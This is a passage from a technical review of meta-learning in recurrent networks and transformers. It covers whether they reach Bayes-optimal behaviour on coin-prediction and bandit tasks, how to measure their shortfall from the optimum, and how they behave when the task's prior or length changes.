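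Many bandit papers report regret, which compares the agent with a player who already knows the best arm. *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) calls this player omniscient. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) defines regret for fixed payout rates, then averages it over the prior to get the Bayes regret. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), Robbins introduced regret in 1952, while much early work on bandits instead sought the highest expected reward under a prior.

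Even the Bayes-optimal agent usually has some regret, so an agent's reasoning should be judged by its shortfall, the expected reward it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent. Regret and shortfall give very different impressions of the two-pull game, with its known 55% arm and its untried arm.

| Agent | Expected reward | Bayes regret | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 | 0.194 | 0 |
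| Always pulls the known arm | 1.100 | 0.203 | 0.008 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 | 0.229 | 0.035 |
| Picks at random | 1.050 | 0.253 | 0.058 |

About 96% of the regret of the agent that never explores is unavoidable. On a particular pair of arms, regret can even rank this agent above the optimal one. If the untried arm gives a reward only 30% of the time, the agent that never explores has no regret, while the optimal agent loses reward by trying that arm. Regret is therefore informative about optimality only when it is averaged over arms drawn from the prior.

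### How many episodes a comparison takes

Reward is a very insensitive measure of how an agent chooses. In the two-pull game, an agent that never explores earns 99% of the optimal reward, and one that picks at random earns 95%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to tell two models apart. Treating each episode as a question, and with independent episodes for the two agents, it becomes

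n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A's score + variance of B's score) / (difference in means)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

The optimal agent's total reward in the two-pull game is 2 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 0.442 and 0 with probability 0.225. Its mean is 1.1083 and its variance is 4 × 1/3 + 0.442 − 1.1083² = 0.547. The agent that never explores makes two independent pulls at 0.55, so its variance is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. The means differ by 0.00833, so

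n = 7.85 × (0.547 + 0.495) / 0.00833² ≈ 118,000 episodes per agent

Mikulik and colleagues used 500 episodes per agent for their 20-pull games. With the same number of episodes in the two-pull game, a test of sampled rewards could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more, which is fifteen times the real difference.

Much of this noise comes from luck in the rewards, since a good choice may go unrewarded and a bad one may be rewarded. The experimenter knows each arm's true payout rate and can credit the agent with the chosen arm's rate instead of the 0 or 1 it received. Mikulik and colleagues reported their results this way. Bandit theorists do much the same with pseudo-regret, which adds up the gaps between the best arm's true rate and the chosen arms' true rates. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) prefers it partly because random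 fluctuations in the rewards would otherwise dominate.

With this scoring, the agent that never explores scores exactly 1.1 every time. The optimal agent's score still varies with the untried arm's rate, but its variance falls to 0.190, so about 21,000 episodes are enough.

Scoring each pull as the chosen arm's posterior expected payout, given the results so far, can reduce the noise further. The optimal agent then scores 0.5 + 0.667 after a success and 0.5 + 0.55 after a failure. The mean is still 1.1083, but the variance is only 0.0034, so about 385 episodes are enough.

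| Credit for each pull | Variance, optimal agent | Variance, agent that never explores | Episodes per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward received | 0.547 | 0.495 | 118,000 |
| True payout rate | 0.190 | 0 | 21,000 |
| Expected payout under the posterior | 0.0034 | 0 | 385 |

An experimenter who has solved the Bellman equation can measure an agent's shortfall without using observed rewards. At each pull, the solution gives the value of the best action and of the action the agent took, and the experimenter records the difference. This difference is zero for any optimal action, even when several are tied. On average, the differences over an episode add up to the shortfall. For the agent that never explores, the difference is 0.0083 on the first pull and zero on the second in every episode, so a single episode is enough to measure its shortfall.

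Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks among its options, because this can change the score being measured. For example, a network that had learned Thompson sampling would pull the known arm first in 55% of two-pull games. At zero temperature it would always pick its more probable option, so it would stop exploring and pull the known arm both times, which would raise its expected reward from 1.074 to 1.100.

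### When episodes are expensive

Measuring distance from the optimum by sampled rewards is especially impractical for large language models, because every pull is a separate query. The two-pull comparison would take 236,000 queries per agent. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, 2024) used about 200,000 queries for all 48 of their GPT-3.5 set-ups. They ran each set-up only 10 or 20 times, mostly for 100 pulls, and found that total reward was too noisy to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

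Two measures can reveal lasting failure in a bandit agent. The first is suffix failure, which occurs when an agent never again chooses the best arm after a given pull. This suggests that it settled too early. The second is how often the agent chooses its least-used arm, since an agent that keeps choosing all arms about equally has failed to settle at all. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) adopted both measures for its bandit experiment because 20 trials were too few for broad claims about reward.

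These measures need a reference agent, because optimal play also produces suffix failures. In the two-pull game, the optimal agent pulls the worse arm last in about 25% of episodes, since a single result is often misleading.

### Controls

Comparing an agent with simple rules shows how much of its score requires learning or exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, alongside Thompson sampling and a rule that favours arms with uncertain payouts. They ran each rule 1,000 times per bandit, which took little compute because the rules don't use a language model. If a network earns no more than the greedy rule, its reward isn't evidence that it explores.

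Mikulik and colleagues applied their measures to networks with random initial weights as well as to trained ones, to show what values the measures give before any learning. This baseline is especially important when comparing internal states, because a flexible mapping may make almost any network's states appear to resemble the optimal agent's.

Training a network with limited memory shows whether a task requires an agent to accumulate evidence. For a coin with a flat prior, the best forecast of the twentieth flip has an average loss of 0.754 bits if it uses all 19 earlier flips and 0.846 bits if it uses only the last three. A network whose average loss is below 0.846 bits must be using older evidence. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, but the benefit of longer windows varied greatly by task.

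Both agents also need to receive the same histories. This is simple for coin flips, but in a bandit task an agent's choices determine what it sees. To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues let the trained network play and fed its actions and rewards to the optimal agent. This method doesn't test histories that the network never produces. A comparison of rewards requires each agent to make its own choices, but both can face the same payout rates and the same random draws. Miller recommends analysing the differences between such paired results. In the two-pull game, sharing the random draws on the known arm would reduce the number of episodes needed from 118,000 to about 90,000.

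Running more episodes measures a trained network more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five training runs and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although the groups had the same true performance. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and reported the spread across them. Ten networks with 500 episodes each do not give 5,000 independent observations, because all of a network's episodes depend on the same training run. Miller found a similar problem with groups of related test questions. Accounting for the grouping more than tripled the standard error on one benchmark.

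Failing to find a difference between a network and the optimum does not show that the network is optimal, since a small or noisy test can miss a real one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method with several safeguards against this. The method compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes changes with known effects, which the test should detect. It also sets equivalence bounds, the largest difference that will count as negligible, in advance. For a bandit, an experimenter might set the bound at 1% of the optimal reward and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies within it. In the two-pull game, however, an agent that never explores would pass this test.

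## Why should training lead a network to the optimal answer?

In meta-training, a network forecasts coin flips and is scored by log loss on each forecast. It never sees the posterior or any coin's hidden rate of heads. Its forecasts should still approach the posterior predictive, because among training sequences that begin with the same flips, the share whose next flip is heads approximates the posterior predictive probability of heads.

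Suppose the experimenter draws 1,200 coins from the flat prior and flips each four times. About 100 of the sequences will begin heads, tails, heads, because that opening has probability 1/12. About 60 of those 100 will continue with another head. A network that must give a single forecast after this opening minimizes its log loss by matching that frequency, 0.6, which is the Bayesian answer. Coins with rates near two thirds make up a larger share of the 100 than of the full 1,200, and coins with rates near 0 or 1 make up a smaller share, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. Sampling produces these proportions, so the network only has to fit the resulting data. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered".

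The network learns to use earlier flips only if each coin's rate is hidden from it. If it also received the rate as an input, it would do best by repeating that number.

### The proof

Write P(θ) for the prior probability of the hidden rate θ, P(s|θ) for the probability of a sequence s at that rate, and π(s) for the probability that the network gives to s, which is the product of its forecasts along the way. The expected log loss in training is

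−Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_s P(s|θ) log π(s)

(For a Beta prior, the sum over θ is an integral.) The network cannot see θ, so π(s) is the same whatever the rate, and the sum over θ can come first. It turns P(s|θ) into the mixture P(s) = Σ_θ P(θ)P(s|θ), the average probability of the sequence over all coins. The expected loss is then

−Σ_s P(s) log π(s)

A network that predicted with the mixture P would have an expected loss of −Σ_s P(s) log P(s). The expected loss of a network that predicts with π differs from this by Σ_s P(s) log(P(s)/π(s)), the KL divergence from the mixture to the network. This excess is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π(s)/P(s) and averaging over the sequences that can occur under P gives Σ_s P(s) ln(π(s)/P(s)) ≤ Σ_s (π(s) − P(s)). The right-hand side is at most zero because P sums to 1 over these sequences and π sums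 to at most 1. The excess is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only if the network agrees with the mixture on every sequence that can occur.

The forecast for the next flip x after a history h is the ratio π(h, x)/π(h). For the mixture, this ratio is

P(h, x)/P(h) = Σ_θ P(θ|h) P(x|θ, h)

which is the posterior predictive. The mixture is one fixed distribution over whole sequences, yet its forecasts adapt, because dividing by the probability of the history reweights the coins.

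### Memory as a state machine

Ortega and colleagues apply this argument to a recurrent network. At each step, the network takes in the last flip and its current memory, and returns a forecast of the next flip and a new memory. Through the training loop described earlier, it learns rules for updating its memory and for forecasting. It has learned both before it is given a new coin, so the Bayesian update is in effect precomputed.

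Such a network is a state machine, and the optimal one for the coin is the machine described earlier, whose states are pairs of counts. To forecast ten flips it needs 55 states, one for each pair that can occur during the first nine flips, although those flips can form 1,023 histories (counting the empty one). The memory must hold more than the current forecast, because the same forecast can require different updates. Under the flat prior, the forecast is one half both before any flips and after one head and one tail, but another head raises it to 2/3 in the first case and only to 3/5 in the second.

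Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 20 cells to make predictions, and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts. A resemblance in two dimensions is only suggestive, but later experiments measured internal states more strictly.

### What the argument assumes

The proof identifies the forecaster with the lowest expected loss. Whether training produces that forecaster depends on several conditions.

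The network's design must be able to express the optimal function, and its memory must be large enough to hold the counts. Every sequence must also start from the same memory state. If the starting state varied with the coin, the network could learn to read the coin's rate from it before the first flip.

The coins must also come from the stated prior. An experimenter who trains a network on coins from Beta(1,5) and scores it against the flat prior will measure large errors even if the network is optimal for the coins it trained on. Ortega and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit this dependence on the training distribution. For example, changing how often each task appears according to the network's performance could teach it a more cautious strategy.

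Training also has to reach the minimum of the loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop short of the minimum, depending on the network, the optimiser and the task.

Finally, the proof concerns the average over all possible sequences, while training uses a finite sample. The coin predictor was trained on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. Under the flat prior, the least likely of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/2,772, so it would appear about 36 times on average. A network could learn this task reasonably well as a table of separate histories. With twenty flips, a sample of the same size would miss more than 90% of the million or so possible sequences. A network that forecasts well on the missing sequences has generalised from other histories, and the proof does not explain why it would. Histories longer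 than any in training do not enter the loss.

### The proof fixes outputs, not mechanism

The loss depends only on the forecasts, so two networks that make the same forecasts have the same loss, even if they compute those forecasts differently. For example, merging the memory states for heads-tails and tails-heads would save memory but would not lower the loss, so training does not directly favor it. Ortega and colleagues point out that in practice the machine often has more memory states than it needs, and that training runs from different starting weights can produce different machines.

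Many procedures give the optimal forecasts. A network could count heads and tails, or track the fraction of heads and the number of flips. It could also hold a probability for each of a hundred possible rates of heads and update them by Bayes' rule after each flip, which would be very nearly exact.

Ortega and colleagues write that trained agents track sufficient statistics in their memory. This is true of an optimal predictor, but it is a weak claim, because any memory that supports the optimal forecasts is a sufficient statistic, including a complete list of the flips. The claim is weaker still for a transformer, which has the whole record in its input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) remark in *Shaking the foundations* that the past is trivially a sufficient statistic of itself.

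### Two ways to train an agent that acts

Training a bandit player to maximize reward directly targets the Bayes-optimal policy. The experimenter draws payout rates from the prior, the network plays, and training raises its average total reward. The network cannot see the rates, so its score is an average over all of them, and the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest average.

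Learning that policy is harder than learning to forecast. Each coin flip is a sample of what the network should have predicted, but a reward doesn't show which arm an optimal agent would have pulled. The network's own choices also determine what data it gets. The two-pull game from earlier, with its known 55% arm and its untried arm, shows how training can push the network away from exploring. If the network still makes its second pull at random, starting with the untried arm earns 0.5 + 0.525 = 1.025 on average, while starting with the known arm earns 0.55 + 0.525 = 1.075. Exploring first earns more only once the network has learned to stay with the untried arm after a success and switch after a failure, and even then the advantage is only 0.008.

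Ortega and colleagues describe one method in which the network estimates the total future reward of each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next action, which is a sampled version of the Bellman equation. The network's choices start out almost random and gradually become less so, which lets it try branches that look poor before settling on a choice.

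The network can instead learn from an expert who knows the payout rates. It predicts which arm the expert would pull and is trained with log loss on that prediction. The mixture proof applies again, with the expert's action in place of the next flip, so the optimal prediction is the posterior probability that each arm is the best one. In the two-pull game, the untried arm beats the known arm in 45% of games, so the network should give it a probability of 0.45 before the first pull. If the network then picks its own arm at random with these probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling.

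Imitating an expert that knows the reward rates is easier to learn, because every step comes with a correct answer, but it doesn't lead to the optimal policy. The expert never needs to explore, so its actions don't reflect the value of information. The student explores only because it is unsure what the expert would do. Even with perfect training, its expected reward in the two-pull game would be 1.074, below the optimal 1.108.

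The difference between Gittins indices and Thompson sampling matters less in long games. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, simulated 1,000 games of a ten-armed bandit, each lasting 1,000 pulls. Early on, an agent that used Gittins indices did significantly better than one that used Thompson sampling, but by the end the two performed at essentially the same level.

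### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

A model that learns from an expert can wrongly treat its own choices as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues illustrate this error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's games correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability one to having picked the prize, when the correct probability is still one half.

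The expert's choice was evidence because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's own choice had no such cause. In the language of causal inference, it is an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside and so reveals nothing about the variable's usual causes. Suppose an agent takes action a and observes o. If the agent counts its action as evidence, its posterior is proportional to

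P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ, a)

If it treats the action as an intervention, the middle factor drops out:

P(θ) × P(o|θ, a)

The agent still learns from the effect of its action, but not from the fact that it acted.

A bandit problem shows how much the middle factor can matter. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues consider five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly unreliable expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that has learned this model but does not know which arm is best pulls one arm. Before the pull, that arm has a 0.20 probability of being the best. The two formulas give the following probabilities afterwards.

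| Result of the pull | Own pull counted as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |

An agent that counts its own pulls as evidence becomes more confident in an arm after the arm fails. The pull multiplies the odds on that arm, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure divides them by only 3, so each failed pull doubles the odds. This arithmetic explains the pattern in a small illustrative simulation with three games per method. The agent pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20 in one game, collecting five rewards, mostly pulled a bad arm in the second, and settled on the best arm in the third. With the correct update, the agent chose the best arm on 4 or 5 of the last five pulls in every game.

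Ortega and Braun derived the correct rule by looking for the agent whose behaviour stays closest, in average KL divergence, to that of an expert who knows the environment. If the calculation treats past actions as ordinary data, the solution is the deluded agent. If it treats them as interventions, the solution is an agent that updates only on observations and acts by sampling an expert from its posterior, which for bandits is Thompson sampling. They also proved that, under certain conditions, this agent's choices converge to those of the right expert. The proof assumes a finite number of possible environments, so it does not directly apply to a bandit whose rates can take any value between 0 and 1.

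Conventional bandit algorithms avoid treating their own choices as evidence about the arms, without any explicit causal reasoning. They take the chosen arm as given and use only the likelihood of the reward, so the probability of choosing that arm never enters the calculation. A network can make this error when it learns to predict actions and observations together as one sequence.

Letting the student make the pulls during training fixes this. The network samples an action from its own forecast and adds it to the record. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the network is trained with log loss on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. Like coin training, it works because the right answer is a frequency in the data. That frequency, and therefore what the same network would learn with the same loss,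 depends on who makes the pulls. Among games in which the uninformed student's first pull was on arm 3 and failed, arm 3 is the best arm in 1 of 13, compared with 1 of 3 when the expert made that pull.

Expert recordings cannot in general replace this procedure. If the student would have chosen differently from the expert, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording cannot supply the missing outcome, because its hidden facts may be different. More recordings and a larger network do not remove the resulting bias, but it shrinks when the observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, which learn from text whose writers knew things the text leaves out, and then treat their own output as if such a writer had produced it.

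### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used ordinary supervised training to teach a transformer from an expert's answers. To train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on bandits, the experimenter draws a bandit from the prior and lets some policy, perhaps a random one, make a series of pulls. The experimenter knows the arms' reward rates and labels the record of pulls with the best arm. The transformer reads the record, outputs a probability for each arm after every pull, and is trained with log loss to predict the label. After training, it can choose an arm based on a finished record. It can also start with an empty record and repeatedly sample an arm from its output, pull it, and add the result to the record.

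Lee and colleagues claim that DPT can perform posterior sampling, which generalises Thompson sampling beyond bandits. For bandits, this follows from the mixture proof. The label is the best arm, which is hidden from the transformer, so the loss is lowest when the output for each arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is best. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained transformer as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one task, and following the best policy for it. The result does not require the transformer to carry out these steps. The transformer outputs the arm probabilities in a single pass, and the only random draw is the choice of an arm. Lee and colleagues describe DPT as a shortcut around the usual procedure.

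Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, place DPT in a wider framework with a prior over environments, a "context algorithm" that collects the records and an "expert algorithm" that supplies the labels. In DPT's case, the policy that training aims at does not depend on the context algorithm, because the context algorithm chooses each pull from the record alone. The probability of each choice is then the same whatever the hidden rates are, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. If the choices also depended on the hidden rates, the pulls in the record would be evidence about the best arm, and DPT would fall into the five-armed delusion as soon as it collected its own record.

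With limited data, the collector also affects which records the network learns to handle. A collector that chooses randomly between two arms pulls the same arm at least 18 times out of 20 in only about 1 game in 2,500, but an agent that has found a good arm does so routinely. Unlimited training data would eventually cover such lopsided records, and Chen and colleagues note that the theory assumes practically unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network. The trained DPTs in their tests departed from exact posterior sampling.

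Even an ideal DPT would match Thompson sampling and not the Bayes-optimal policy, because its label is the best arm however many pulls remain.

### What a transformer can represent, and what it learns

All these arguments depend on the network being able to express its target. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that a transformer can express a broad class of interactive algorithms. They describe an algorithm by a state, a rule for updating that state and a rule for choosing the next action. Thompson sampling fits this description, with the posterior as its state. So does the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which tracks each arm's pull count and total reward, and pulls the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more often.

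They show that, for any fixed number of turns and any error ε above zero, some transformer with fixed weights has action probabilities within total variation distance ε of the algorithm's after every permitted history. Their construction adds a summary position to the record at each turn. One block copies the previous summary, the last action and the last result into the new position and applies the update rule. Each application of this block completes the next summary, so the depth grows in proportion to the number of turns. A final block turns the latest summary into action probabilities.

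The theorem needs smooth updates and action probabilities that never reach zero. UCB always pulls the top-scoring arm, so Wu and colleagues replace that rule with one that favours high scores but can still pick any arm. They also mix Thompson sampling with a small amount of random choice. The loss in reward is at most ε times the number of turns times the largest possible total. In a 20-pull game with yes/no rewards, this bound is 400ε, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires ε of about 0.00025. A real network could miss that standard of accuracy and still lose much less than the bound.

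The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Wu and colleagues tested whether training does, first by training transformers to imitate a given algorithm. The networks closely matched UCB on bandits with Beta priors, and they closely matched an exact Bayesian planner and a standard reinforcement-learning method on other tasks. Because the experimenters supplied the algorithm, these results show that training can find weights that approximate it, but not that a network would arrive at it without being trained to imitate it.

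They then removed the teacher and trained the networks on reward alone. In this task, an agent must identify a hidden target and can first consult tools with known costs and reliabilities. The task is small enough to solve exactly by working backwards. Networks rewarded only for the final outcome behaved more like the optimal planner than like any of the other three candidate policies. Networks rewarded for immediate progress at each step behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The same kind of transformer can represent both policies, and the reward determined which one it came closer to.

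Wu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that maximising the step rewards is sure to give an optimal result only if, after every history, each action that is best for the total of the step rewards is also best for the final outcome. The two-pull game shows how this condition can fail. If each pull is scored only by its immediate expected payout, the known arm (0.55) ranks above the untried one (0.5), although the optimal agent starts with the untried arm. In the tool task, giving each action more credit for later progress moved the networks towards the optimal planner. The two kinds of reward produced the same contrast in a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when the researchers described the tools in words.

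These comparisons show which of a few candidate policies is closest to the network's behavior, but not how the network computes its choices. The reward experiments used only the tool task, so they do not show which bandit algorithm a transformer would learn from reward.

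## Do small networks reach the optimum, and do they keep it when the task changes?

Small recurrent networks can match the optimal forecaster at predicting coin flips and come very close to optimal play in short bandit games, but they do clearly worse than optimal in long games with many arms. When the task changes, their performance depends mostly on whether the prior they learned in training still fits the new task.

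### The first bandit experiments

In 2016 two groups trained recurrent networks on bandits by reward alone and compared them with standard bandit rules. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a 48-cell LSTM on two-armed bandits, with payout rates drawn from a flat prior and 100 pulls per episode. Before each pull, the network received its last choice, the reward from it and the pull number. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound rule, but higher than that of the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

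These results come from well-tuned networks rather than typical ones. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor, picked the five that performed best on half of the test bandits, and reported how those five performed on the other half.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) varied the numbers of arms and pulls, used flat priors, and tested each agent on 1,000 bandits per setting. The table gives the average total rewards.

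| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
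| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, the network scored slightly higher than the Gittins index. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), which repeats this grid of tests with an attention-based network, gives a likely reason. The index is designed for endless games, so a network can beat it in a short one by settling on an arm sooner. But some of the lead must be luck, because no agent's true average can be as high as 6.8. Working backwards from the last pull puts the best possible average at about 6.7, and it is the same with 10 arms as with 50 because ten pulls can reach at most ten arms.

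The ten-pull games are also a weak test of exploration, because the greedy rule earns about as much in them as the index does. The 100-pull game with 50 arms is a better test, because the greedy rule falls 7.2 short of the index there. The network makes up nearly all of that difference.

In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned about 25 less than the index, far too much to be chance. To test whether the network or its training caused the gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate records of Gittins play. It then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a much better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

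Wang and colleagues also built a game in which gathering information means giving up immediate reward. One target arm always gives a reward of 5, and nine others always give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the target, so that 0.2 means arm 2. Episodes last five pulls. On average, an agent that starts with the informative arm and then stays on the target earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while an agent that searches the other ten arms one by one earns 11. The network learned to pull the informative arm first. Thompson sampling with the true prior never pulls that arm, because it is never the best one, so it cannot trade immediate reward for information as the network did in this game.

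That success may have depended on how the network received its rewards. Wang and colleagues gave each possible value of the last reward its own input to make learning easier. In 2025, Kuo and colleagues set a similar game without this encoding, and a recurrent network trained on reward alone struggled. A network solved the game only with an added module that learned to predict the next observation and reward and passed its summary of the history to the part that chose the arm.

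### Fourteen tasks with a reference agent

The 2016 studies compared networks mainly with competing decision rules. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks for which they could also compute an optimal agent, or a close approximation of one for the bandits. Their ten prediction tasks included three with coins, each under a different Beta prior, three with three-sided dice, each under a different prior, two with normally distributed numbers and two with exponentially distributed numbers. The four bandits each had two arms. Two bandits gave yes/no rewards, and the other two gave normally distributed rewards. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

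Each network had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers. For prediction tasks, the layers were 32 units wide and training lasted 10 million steps. For bandits, they were 256 units wide and training lasted 100 million steps. In principle, a width of three would have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks learned more slowly and less steadily. For each task, the experimenters trained ten networks from different random starting weights and tested them on 500 episodes.

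The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents on both prediction and bandit tasks. The evidence is weaker for bandits because agents that explore very differently can earn similar total reward.

Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks through training, and found that they learned to perform well in some parts of the episode before others. They measured the distance in behaviour between every pair of networks, and between each network and the optimal agent, and plotted the results as a map. The ten runs took somewhat different paths at first, then converged on the optimal agent's behaviour.

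They conclude that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of meta-training, meaning that training stops changing the network's behaviour once it is optimal. Ten runs that converge to the same behaviour are good evidence of this for tasks of this size. But training can also settle on other behaviour, or become very slow before it reaches the optimum, and the 50-arm result of Duan and colleagues looks like such a case.

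On the three-sided dice and the more precise of the normal tasks, the control networks that saw only a window of recent steps nearly matched the LSTM once the window covered the whole episode. On other tasks, their performance levelled off below the LSTM's. A window that long includes all the evidence, so the shortfall on those tasks must have come from the network's design or training.

### Longer episodes

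Mikulik and colleagues then ran their networks, trained on 20-step episodes, for 30 steps. The networks generalised to the extra ten steps in the forecasts and bandit choices that the paper plots, so their memory evidently did not break down as soon as an episode ran longer than those in training.

For coins, though, this is an easy test, because little remains to be learned after 20 flips. With a flat prior, a forecaster that stops learning at flip 20 and repeats its last forecast has an average excess log loss below 0.01 bits on each of the next ten flips. A network that had stopped counting would therefore score almost as well over those flips as one that was still counting. Telling the two apart would require much longer episodes or a coin whose bias changes.

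### Hidden rates that shift

If a coin's rate can change without warning, two running counts are no longer enough, because old flips may come from a rate that no longer applies. The optimal forecaster has to weigh every possible set of times the rate might have changed. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks on such coins, drawing the rate for each stretch between changes from Beta(1/2,1/2).

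After one head, a forecaster who knows that the coin will stay the same gives another head a probability of 3/4. If there is an even chance that someone swaps in a fresh coin before the second flip, the best forecast is the average of 3/4 and 1/2, or 5/8.

With 256 flips there are 2^255 ways to divide the sequence into stretches of constant rate, and exact prediction is practical only for certain priors over the changes. Genewein and colleagues used two such priors. Under partition tree weighting (PTW), the rate changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on, which gives four changes on average. Under the other prior, LIN, the chance of a change is 1/2 after the first flip of a stretch, 1/4 after the second and 1/6 after the third, so a rate becomes less likely to change the longer it has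 lasted.

The networks tested were plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with a stack memory, and 16-layer transformers. Each design was trained ten times, and each test used 10,000 sequences of 256 flips. On LIN coins, every network in every run matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. On PTW coins, the best run of each design was close to optimal, though the plain recurrent network did slightly worse than the rest. Some designs also trained less reliably than others. When the changes came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a forecaster that is told of each change.

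The networks also learned a task with no known exact solution, in which the length of each stretch was drawn uniformly from 1 to 256. They beat LIN, a strong general-purpose predictor, on this task. Meta-training may therefore produce good predictors even when no exact solution is known, although nobody can then tell how far from optimal they are.

Wang and colleagues tested a bandit version in 2016. The two payout rates always added up to 1 and jumped during the episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others, and the network had to infer from its rewards which kind of episode it was in. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling, the upper confidence bound rule, and a simple learning rule that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. When the researchers fitted that simple rule to the network's choices, the fraction was larger in the episodes with frequent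 jumps. The network was discounting old evidence faster when the payout rates changed more often, as an optimal agent should.

In a much harder test of length than the one at 30 steps, Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on PTW sequences of 256 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The gap between the networks and the exact predictor grew with sequence length for every design, though it grew least for the LSTMs. In an example with 512 flips, the transformer's predictions began to get worse at flip 256, where its training sequences had ended, while the recurrent networks' predictions remained stable.

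Only part of this decline is a failure to handle length. Under PTW, a change is most likely at the midpoint, which is flip 128 in a sequence of 256 but flip 256 in a sequence of 512. A network trained on the shorter sequences therefore learns the wrong prior for the longer ones. In a 512-flip example without any change, most of the LSTM's shortfall came around flips 128 and 384. In another experiment, networks trained on 32 flips did worse on longer sequences than networks trained at those lengths. They also did worse on shorter sequences, probably because of the wrong prior, since shorter sequences put no extra strain on memory.

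### A wrong prior

An agent can update its beliefs correctly and still predict badly. Suppose a network is trained on coins whose probabilities of heads are drawn from Beta(1,5), so most seldom land heads, and it becomes exactly optimal for them. It is then tested on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the network gives the next head a probability of 9/16, or 0.56, while an optimal forecaster with a flat prior would give 0.75.

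The network has made no reasoning error and would pass the invariance and martingale tests. It could still predict worse than a less coherent forecaster with a more suitable prior.

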